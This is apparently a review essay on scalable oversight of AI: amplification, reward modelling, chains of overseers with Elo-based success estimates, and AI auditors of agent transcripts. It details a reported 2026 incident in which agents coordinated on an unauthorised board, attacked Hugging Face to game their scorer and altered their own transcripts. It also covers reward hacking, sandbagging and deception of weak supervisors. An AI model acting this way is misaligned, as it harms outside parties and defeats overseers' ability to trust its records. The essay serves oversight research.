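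Even if every result is correct, a reviewer can combine them incorrectly. Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds and reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten repeat the same evidence under one shared assumption, the odds may be only 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that the system is dangerous. Research by copies of one model is especially likely to share assumptions.

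Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents could produce misleading safety assessments without intending to sabotage the research. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make mistakes that reviewers miss, and some of these may be unlike any human mistake. Agents can also produce more papers than people can read carefully. In most fields, later experiments eventually expose an error, but an error in a safety assessment could lead a laboratory to release a dangerous system before that happens.

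This argument is about future research, and so far there is some evidence against it. Wen and colleagues found the agents' methods understandable, and say that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. But they expect methods that are hard to verify to appear if training rewards only results. They also had a score they could use to choose which methods to examine.

Instead of using the score, developers could train agents on related tasks that people can check. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would also become good at designing new ones. But to know whether the skill had transferred, someone would have to judge the new tests, which people already could not do reliably. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will also learn their flaws.

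The alternative is a protocol such as debate, which breaks a large judgement into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help if the smaller judgements are easier, but experts will still disagree about some of them, such as how relevant an experiment is. They also say existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain and correlated answers. Prover-estimator debate at least works with probabilities, though nobody has yet shown that models can learn to play it well.

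Researchers can test possible replacements on questions where someone else knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest sandwiching experiments, or giving agents the notes from a finished research project whose results are too recent for the agents to have seen. Another team could hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many the reviewers miss. This last test would measure supervision directly, but it would have the same drawback as planting bugs to train a verifier.

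Agents may also be less capable at open-ended research than their benchmark scores suggest. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* reports on a study co-written by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, in which agents gave up on promising leads too early and neglected outside feedback. The study assessed only two papers written by agents, and some of its design choices were subjective.

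Anthropic suggests using better weak-to-strong methods to train the agents to evaluate work that has no score, such as planning a research project. The methods would then have to work on tasks where nobody can measure how much of the gap they recover. The mathematics and code tasks both had known answers, so the researchers could see that the agents' best method worked only half as well on code as on mathematics.

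## Chains of overseers, each supervising a stronger system

In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, students recovered much more of the performance gap when the teacher was close to them in size. This suggests crossing a large difference in capability in small steps. A person supervises a model slightly more capable than she is, that model helps her supervise a more capable one, and so on until the last system is far more capable than any she could have judged alone. But every step has to work, because an early overseer's mistake can affect every later system.

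### Learning to replace a team of copies

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version called iterated amplification. A person breaks a difficult question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the person's final answer directly. Once a single copy can do roughly what the person and several copies did together, the person can use the improved copies on harder questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person and the copies also oversee the model by examining it while it learns to imitate them.

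Suppose a city has to choose between two public transport designs, and it would take ten years to see how well either one works. The person might ask copies of the model to compare the costs, usefulness and risks of the two designs. She then decides how much extra cost a better service is worth. No outside measure defines a good answer, so the model has to learn such value judgements from how she combines the copies' answers.

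Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, a rule maps each of 64 items to an item in the same set, and the model must find the item reached from a given starting item after, for example, 40 applications of the rule. The program queries a copy of the model for the item reached after 20 applications, then for the item reached from there after another 20. The copies can answer because they have already learned from questions about 10 applications, and so on down to steps that the program can look up.

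The model needed only modestly more training steps to learn all five tasks than a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. A second model learned to imitate how the program split questions, so the program was needed only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

Mistakes can build up in this process. Suppose the model reproduces its team's answer correctly 99% of the time, and every answer depends on two correct subanswers. Accuracy is then 99% at the first level, 97% at the second and 73% at the fifth, which is the level needed for 32 or more applications of the rule. In the toy tasks, training kept such errors rare enough for the method to work, and the program could return a question mark when the subanswers contradicted each other. But the program had a correct way to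 split every question. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments cannot show whether people could split real problems correctly.

### Assistants for the person who evaluates

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which splits up the evaluation of a task instead of the task itself. A user first trains an agent on a task she can judge, using a reward model that learns from her feedback. This agent then helps her evaluate a second agent, which works on a harder task, and the second can help her evaluate a third.

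The main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel each time the agent needs feedback would take the user far too long. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user would judge the novel from their reports. Most educated people can do these jobs, so she can train the assistants with her own feedback.

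In the original proposal for recursive reward modelling, the user gives feedback at every stage, so *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) goes too far in describing the method as removing people from the loop entirely after the first iteration. However, the assistants take over a growing share of the user's work, and she depends increasingly on reports she has no time to check.

The proposal assumes that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to write.

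The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If the assistants check plot, grammar and characters but not plagiarism, an agent could earn high rewards by copying passages from published novels. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger ones in the next, or whether training could correct them.

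### When a problem resists splitting

In iterated amplification, a person can split a question into subquestions clumsily and slowly, as long as the person and the copies of the model together do somewhat better than one copy alone. An incomplete list may therefore still produce progress, whereas in recursive reward modelling a missing check gives the next agent something to exploit.

Even so, some flaws come from how the parts interact. The engineer at the bank could ask copies of a model whether each file in the 30,000-line change handles its own transactions correctly. The copies could correctly answer yes for every file, and the system could still freeze because two files lock the same pair of accounts in opposite orders and each waits for the other. To catch this, she would have to ask about lock order, and she may not know enough about the agent's method to think of the question.

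*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* raises a similar objection, that relying on humans to split up tasks is hard to scale to complex ones. It proposes training a stronger AI system to divide a task into pieces that a human-level system can judge. This would help with the locks if the stronger system were honest, but a dishonest one could leave out the revealing question.

Models have become better at delegation since these proposals appeared. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trained agents to pass parts of a task to copies of themselves, up to ten levels deep, and the agents solved much harder tasks than those in training. Models can therefore learn useful ways to split work, but the paper does not test whether a weaker overseer could rely on the result. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points to a further difficulty. If one network both solves the subtasks and writes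 the criteria for grading them, rewarding both through the same task score could raise the grades without improving the work. The method therefore trains the grading criteria with a separate signal.

### Rating the two sides

Neither of the 2018 proposals estimated how likely a whole chain is to succeed. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate this for nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They wanted a number that people could compare with safety standards in other industries, such as the US limit of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan calls the same idea "bootstrapping". According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI laboratory has been documented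 using scalable oversight protocols of this general kind in production.

Engels and colleagues measured single steps as games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the overseer has a score of E_G and its opponent has E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A player's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two players' scores. Players with equal scores each win 50% of the time. A player who is 100 points ahead wins about 64% of the time, and one who is 400 points ahead wins 91%.

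Engels and colleagues gave each model two scores for each game, one as overseer and one as the system being overseen, because a model that lies well may be bad at noticing lies. They had the models play in all pairings and chose the scores that best fitted the results. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers.

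They then related skill at a game, E, to general ability, g, with three straight pieces:

E = E₁ if g ≤ g₁

E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂

E = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

A model with general ability below g₁ is too weak to play properly, and one above g₂ already plays as well as the game allows. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds α points of skill.

All three pieces appeared in a counting game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models had to write programs to play it. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then 6, 11, 16 and 21, so a model that has found this strategy gains nothing from being more capable. For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues left out the flat pieces if a simpler line explained the results well enough.

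### Mafia and debate

In Mafia, five villagers act as the overseer and try to identify one secret enemy, called the Mafia. At night, the Mafia eliminates a villager. During the day, the surviving players hold three rounds of discussion, speaking once per round in random order, and then vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia, and the Mafia wins once only one villager remains. The villagers can therefore still win after one wrong vote, but not after two. Models with higher general ratings were better at both deception as the Mafia and detection as villagers, and detection improved more.

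In the debate game, two debaters argue for opposite answers over three rounds. The same debater always goes first, and both can see everything said so far. The judge is the overseer and wins by picking the right answer from the transcript, without access to any source text. Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four collections, including the QuALITY stories and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

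The judge's skill rose with general ability on three of the four collections, while the debaters' score stayed about the same. We would expect this if more capable debaters argue better for both right and wrong answers. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, neither side improved much.

### Multiplying the chances

To get from single games to a chain, Engels and colleagues divide the distance in general ability into n equal steps. The starting overseer plays against a system one step above it. A system at that level then becomes the overseer and plays against the next, until the chain reaches the target. The whole chain succeeds only if every overseer wins, so its success rate is the product of the separate chances:

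P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose both sides gain one point of skill for each point of general ability. Every step then has the same chance of success, and the formula becomes

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]⁻ⁿ

The general gap, G, is how far the target is above the starting overseer on the leaderboard. The domain gap, D, is the target's skill at defeating oversight minus the starting overseer's skill at overseeing. D − G is therefore the opponent's lead when both players have the same general ability, and G/n is the lead it gains from being one step ahead.

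| Steps | G = 400, D = 0 | G = 400, D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

With a domain gap of 0, the overseer has an advantage of 400 skill points over an opponent of equal general ability. If a single step covers the whole distance, the opponent is 400 general points ahead and the contest is even. With two steps, each opponent is only 200 general points ahead, so the overseer keeps an advantage of 200 skill points and wins 76% of the time. The probability of winning both contests is 0.76 × 0.76, or 0.58. With three steps, each contest is easier, but success requires three wins, and the overall probability is lower than with two steps.

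With a domain gap of 400, neither side has an advantage at equal ability. Using two steps instead of one raises the overseer's chance of winning each contest from 9% to 24%, but its chance of winning both is only 6%. Replacing one step with two equally difficult ones helps only if the chance of winning each is greater than the square root of the original chance, which here is 30%. An overseer without an advantage at equal ability never reaches even odds, however small the steps become, so a longer chain is almost certain to fail somewhere.

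This result depends on the slopes. If overseers gained two points of skill per general point and their opponents only one, two steps in the first column would succeed 69% of the time instead of 58%, because the second overseer would be much better at the game. If the opponents gained faster, later steps would be harder than earlier ones.

Engels and colleagues applied the calculation to the lines they fitted for each game, choosing the number of steps from 1 to 20 that gave the best result. At a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. In the forum version of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they write that the success rate quickly falls to almost zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

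The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The chain also contributes little to it. If the debaters' score does not change with their capability, vastly more capable debaters are no harder for the first judge than slightly more capable ones, and extra steps can only add chances to fail. The best chain is then a single debate before the starting judge. A reader of the forum post asked whether the judge's own resistance to deception would limit debate, and in this calculation it would.

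The figure for Mafia may be too low. Engels and colleagues say that random players almost never win in any of the games except Debate. But if each vote in Mafia eliminated a player at random, the villagers would win 38% of games that start with a day and 47% of those that start with a night. Falling back on random votes could therefore work better than the estimated chain, although a persuasive opponent might instead lead the villagers to do worse than chance.

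### From winning a game to trusting a successor

The 14 models in the study had leaderboard ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. A gap of 400 is larger than this range, so all four headline figures depend on extending the fitted lines and assuming they do not flatten out. The strongest model was the version of ChatGPT-4o available in early 2025. Newer systems are far more capable, and their position on these lines is unknown.

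The leaderboard is also an uncertain measure of ability, because people vote for answers they like. Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some irregularities in the counting game. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) gives a more direct reason for doubt. It rated ten models in a smaller version of Mafia, and smaller models repeatedly did better than their makers' flagship models. If general ability does not reliably predict skill at deception and detection, equal steps up the leaderboard will not bring equal increases in difficulty.

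All the deception came from prompts. Engels and colleagues say they could not feasibly train all the models they tested to deceive, because many were proprietary and could not be trained this way. A model that had learned through training to evade oversight might be much harder to catch than one following an instruction for a single game.

The formula also treats the steps as independent. If two overseers share strengths and blind spots, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that both succeed can be higher than the product of their separate chances. With a 76% chance at each step, it could be as high as 76% instead of 58%. But an overseer that learned from a slightly flawed predecessor may have less than a 76% chance, even if its general ability is as high as planned. Engels and colleagues accept that dependence between steps could either reduce errors or make them worse.

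A larger problem is that the calculation treats each defeated system as the trusted overseer in the next step. But catching a liar, as villagers do when they vote out the Mafia, is no reason to trust the liar as an overseer. A real chain needs some way to use successful detection to train the system to be honest. The study did not include any training, so the chance of winning a game is at best a proxy for the chance that such training works.

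This substitute could be wrong in either direction. An overseer that catches only 10% of deception attempts would catch at least one of 20 independent attempts 88% of the time, which might be enough to reject the system before it does serious harm. However, training on the overseer's verdicts could teach the system to avoid the kinds of deception the overseer catches, leaving the rest in place.

Later papers sometimes simplify the findings. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises them as showing that oversight success falls as the capability gap grows, but in Debate, stronger debaters made little difference when the judge was fixed. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) correctly reports that success falls below 52% at a gap of 400, but 51.7% was the best of four results and the other three were below 14%.

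### Chains with real training

Researchers have trained chains of models to pass on skills, a simpler goal than passing on honesty. *Trust Functions* (2026) used weak-to-strong training in strategy games, with each student becoming the teacher of a larger one. The chain ran from a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters to a student with 14 billion. The method uses a filter to determine when to trust the teacher's labels. With the filter, the final student scored 48.2 when trained through the chain and 44.1 when trained directly by the smallest teacher. Without the filter, the scores were 39.1 and 38.1, respectively.

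*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the opposite with another training method, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's assessment of them. Only the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, learned its skill by reinforcement learning. A 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% when it learned from this model directly and 76.8% at the end of a chain. Chains also did worse at the two smaller sizes tested, and longer chains scored slightly lower than shorter ones.

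The difference between these results is consistent with Engels and colleagues' arithmetic, since intermediate steps should help most when each one loses little. The filter may have made each step more reliable. But the two experiments also differed in their tasks and training methods, so neither one explains the other's result.

Both experiments used students with no reason to mislead their teachers. *Thinking Out Loud* describes work by Yang and colleagues in which strong models increasingly deceived weak supervisors as the capability gap grew. Yang and colleagues tried intermediate models as a remedy. A chain for supervising such systems would need to measure honesty at every step, because a student can inherit its teacher's skill and still deceive it.

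## Supervising more agents than people can read

Supervision can fail because there is too much work to check, as well as because the work is hard to check. This happened to the engineer at the bank when three more large changes arrived on the same morning. OpenAI had the same problem in July 2026 with more than a thousand agents at once. The inquiry that followed is an unusually detailed record of people using AI to find out what other AI systems had done.

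### The incident of July 2026

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent tries to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. It started tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have worked alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Some press reports give higher numbers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) has "thousands" of agents on the board.)

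ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the required way. Agents with these impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and the message board let them do this together. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

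Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. Yet the investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none did. One agent dropped a plan to email an outsider after another vetoed it, but ethical objections rarely limited what agents did. Unlike a critic in a debate, these agents were apparently not rewarded for objecting, so a large group of agents will not necessarily keep its own members from misbehaving.

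### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. About 87% of these entries were fragments of roughly 5,900 files that the agents had split up to post.

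Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of three million tokens has over two million words, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to finish it. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person almost a hundred years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. They used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

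1. The model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour at a time, such as taking part in the attack, helping other agents or deceiving people. It listed the relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. There were twelve such searches.
2. An analysis agent, often directing several others, read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest. It went back to the transcripts where necessary and wrote a summary with examples.
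3. The investigators read summaries, many of the messages and selected parts of transcripts, most of which the agents had picked out for them.

The report's best-known number, 700 attackers, comes from the first of the twelve searches, so it too depends on a model's classification.

Delegation also gave the investigators more to read. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators used this to write a report that is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches, including those on large joint projects and on the agents' team structures.

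### What the investigators could check

Their most useful check was for missing data. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the attack. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an agent try to trace each one to its author. Of the 15 messages about Hugging Face, it could trace only three to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the set covered about 30% of the activity, then supplied around 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple text search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the agent found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

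The investigators could also check the timing of events. Most actions in the transcripts had no timestamp, so they estimated times from the few that did. To test the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

Both checks compared an agent's work with something already known, but this was seldom possible for the summaries. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice such mistakes for some time. An early search for deception missed that some agents had altered what their own transcripts recorded. A dedicated search later found 96 transcripts with such changes, about 7% of the total, but missed others, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. The share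 of agents counted as showing a clear interest in tampering also depended on the definition. It was at least 20% by a strict standard and about 50% by looser ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

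All the altered records that Wijk and colleagues saw were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler changes. The agents they used for the search found very little reasoning about how to hide from people, which is reassuring only if those agents searched well and reported honestly. The message board was probably intact, but agents had gained control of the system that stored it by 19 July, a day before OpenAI made its copy.

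### Records that an agent cannot change

The agents worked on faking the record because they expected a model to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had reached the answer in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes a theoretical model by the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which more frequent audits deter some violations but give the remaining violators a stronger reason to hide what they did. A drop in detected violations can therefore mean that agents are behaving better or that they are hiding more. In the model, infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent does not know in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty is large enough.

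Gans and Holden also consider an agent that is given an impossible task and earns credit only for completing it. Such an agent loses little by cheating, so they suggest also giving credit for recognising that the task cannot be done safely. Their explanation fits the July incident well, but their paper has no experiment, and real agents may not weigh gains and losses this way.

Someone also has to hold the agents' records. OpenAI had transcripts for nearly all the agents on the message board because it ran them all. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents increasingly deal with agents from other organisations, and that some of the resulting failures are beyond any one organisation's controls. If an incident involved agents from twenty companies, an investigator might have to request logs from each of them.

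### Testing auditors against human labels

The METR investigators could not measure how often their agents were wrong, because nobody knew the right answers for the 1,300 transcripts. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. These came from MALT, a METR collection of transcripts of advanced models working on software and research tasks. In 2025, METR had human reviewers label some of them for misbehaviour and tested how well models could find the same cases. Hall and Thompson repeated this test with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset of risky actions that agents take for ordinary users.

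The study covered two kinds of misbehaviour in the METR data, reward hacking and sandbagging. A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, gives figures of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

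Some of the reward hacking was easy to recognise. On a programming problem, OpenAI's o3 model changed the function that scored its work so that it would always pass, and its reasoning described what the change would do. Every auditor agreed with the human reviewers about this case, but the auditors missed some less obvious ones.

The sandbagging figure is less certain because most of the cases were artificial. Researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instruction from the transcript. A model that had learned to underperform might leave fewer traces. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify the underperforming ones. Methods that relied only on the models' behaviour failed when a model convincingly imitated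 a weaker one.

Human labels also limit what either result can show, because they cover only misbehaviour that a person could recognise in a transcript. If an auditor finds a real case that the reviewers missed, the test counts it as a false alarm.

### When most alarms are false

When misbehaviour is rare, most of an auditor's flags can be false alarms, even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, of which 1% contain misbehaviour. An auditor that catches 98% of the bad transcripts flags 980 of the 1,000. If it also flags 5% of the 99,000 transcripts without misbehaviour, it adds 4,950 false alarms. Only about 17% of the 5,930 flags are then correct, and that share falls as misbehaviour becomes rarer.

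| Share of transcripts that are bad | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

OpenTools mentions 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At these error rates, that would mean about 3% of the transcripts were bad. The METR inquiry had the same problem on a small scale. Its search for agents that considered alerting people returned ten results, of which four to seven were wrong.

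If 1% of transcripts are bad, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the flags to be real. A company can usually lower the rate by making the auditor less quick to flag transcripts, but the auditor will then miss more real cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not good enough when a company has to catch nearly every case.

A second auditor could check the flags from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first auditor's, it would confirm 960 of the 980 real cases and only about 250 of the 4,950 false alarms, so about 80% of the remaining flags would be real. But if both auditors flagged the same innocent behaviour, the second would confirm most of the first one's false alarms and add very little.

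Hall and Thompson consider auditors far more useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. If f is the share of transcripts that the auditor flags, the share that are actually bad is

(f − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05)

In the example, f is 5.93%, which gives an estimate of exactly 1% without anyone having to know which flags are real. However, the estimate is sensitive to the false alarm rate, which may be different on new transcripts. If the auditor wrongly flagged 5.5% of innocent transcripts instead of 5%, the formula would give 1.5% instead of the true 1%. The company would need people to label a fresh sample from time to time to keep the estimate accurate.

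### What volume does to reviewers

At half an hour per flag, one person would need about a year and a half to review the 5,930 flags in the example, and a transcript of several million tokens would probably take longer than half an hour. Somebody has to decide which flags to open. Overman and Bayati model this choice between trusting and overseeing as a game.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that doing this kind of work also makes people worse at it. They draw on decades of research on automation, beginning with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. People who supervise automated systems tend to accept suggestions even when they are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. People who have to approve one action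 after another eventually stop looking closely at each one. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

With an AI auditor, these habits could cause errors in either direction. A reviewer with automation bias might confirm false alarms because the auditor's reports sound confident. A tired reviewer might dismiss every alarm, which would be right 83% of the time in the example but would miss every real case. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers may train the next model on careless approvals, creating a feedback loop.

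One position paper proposes that developers build in pauses at important decisions and design displays that help people work out what an agent is doing and why. It also proposes that employers rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and let them keep practising the work they supervise. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from programmers' own accounts, so the effect on people who review agents all day is still largely unmeasured. The proposals would also slow reviewers down, and none would reduce the number of flags. They make most sense together with an auditor that sends people fewer and better cases.

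### Answers that a person can rerun

People can rely less on trust in an auditor if its answers are easy to test. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan for this at Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems. Transluce wants to train a model that answers questions about another model, called the subject, and backs up each answer with a program that a person can run.

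Steinhardt's example is a search for situations in which the subject sandbags. The program generates 20 tasks of a certain kind and gives each one to the subject twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports a gap. The oversight model has to predict which kinds of task will produce a gap.

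Programs like this also supply the training data. Transluce plans to generate many varied programs from published research papers. Some would change the subject's prompt, some would retrain the subject, and others would alter its internal activity. The oversight model would learn to predict some of a program's results from the others, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. It would then practise harder searches through RLVR, and finally learn to turn plain-language questions into programs. Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because the results come from running the programs.

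That is true of the program's results, but the program may test the question poorly. In the sandbagging example, one AI model writes the tasks and another rates the replies. If the second model gives confident answers higher ratings, the program could report a gap when the label only makes the subject sound less confident. Chance can also produce a gap. Suppose the rating of a reply varies at random by about two points. With 20 tasks, a subject that never sandbags would still show a gap above 1.5 points on roughly nine of every 1,000 kinds of task. A reviewer could identify most of these chance gaps by running the program again on new tasks, which is harder to do with an auditor's written opinion.

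The plan also requires access to the model being investigated. The METR investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the attackers because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Even with access, investigators would still need the transcripts to learn what 1,200 copies of the model did on a particular day in July, because running it again shows only how it tends to behave.

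### An auditor with the same weaknesses

The METR inquiry used GPT-5.6 Sol to study a group of attackers, about 5% of which were running on the same model. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a model willing to join such a group may also be willing to excuse or cover up what the group did, and may share the other agents' blind spots. They add that reading the transcripts might have made the analysis agents more inclined to collude. They did not notice any analysis agent lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

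An auditor model from a different company might help, and Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models are lenient towards other models from the same company. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. There may also be fewer usable auditors than expected. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts in Hall and Thompson's study, though Hall and Thompson think a different prompt might have changed this. The METR investigators had a similar difficulty and could work properly only after OpenAI turned off the filters that block requests about hacking.

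A person can also read a small part of the material. Anthropic tested its audit procedure on three models it had built to commit sabotage. The automated auditor exposed one of them on its own. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts the auditor had scored highest for worrying behaviour. So an auditor that fails to recognise sabotage can still lead a person to it, as long as it scores the relevant transcripts highly.

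Nobody reads transcripts that get low scores, which is a reason to add some randomly chosen transcripts to the ones people read. Random sampling works well for common behaviour. With 1,300 transcripts, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of the 96 that agents had altered. But if only three transcripts had contained something serious, the sample would have had about a 21% chance of including any of them.

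Checks that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as a text search for the name of the message board, avoid the objection more completely because they involve no model that could side with an agent. In the METR inquiry, however, agents wrote the details of most of the search patterns used to sort the messages, and the investigators did not have time to inspect them all.

Auditors who are more independent also need companies' permission to investigate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR called on companies soon after the attack to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to admit outside evaluators, but according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop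 AI from going rogue*, this is voluntary and the companies keep considerable control over what the evaluators can see and publish. In the July inquiry, OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

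## Whether results with present models carry over to much stronger ones

Researchers could score the experiments described so far because a person or a program could supply the right answers. Nobody will be able to check a system far more capable than any person this way, so developers will have to trust that a method still works for the reasons it works now. Each method requires something different from the AI systems and from whoever supervises them.

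| Method | What the AI systems have to do | What the supervisor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Find and explain the real flaws in each other's answers | Tell sound objections from unsound ones |
| Prover-verifier games | Mislead the verifier in training as skilfully as a deceptive system would later | Label the misleading solutions correctly |
| Weak-to-strong training | Use what they know instead of imitating the teacher | Avoid mistakes that follow a learnable pattern |
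| Chains of overseers | Stay honest when they become overseers | Catch deception at every step |
| AI auditors | Report misbehaviour by systems like themselves | Recheck enough reports to notice the bad ones |

Most of these methods also work better if the systems make different mistakes, which researchers can measure with the models they already have.

### When judges share their mistakes

Suppose three AI judges each give the wrong verdict on 10% of answers, and a majority vote decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

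3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If the judges always err on the same answers, the vote is wrong 10% of the time and the two extra judges add nothing.

Real judges probably fall in between. If half of each judge's errors come from answers that fool all three, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding judges would hardly help, because the shared errors would remain. A panel of nine would still be wrong on 5% of answers, compared with 0.09% if all errors were independent.

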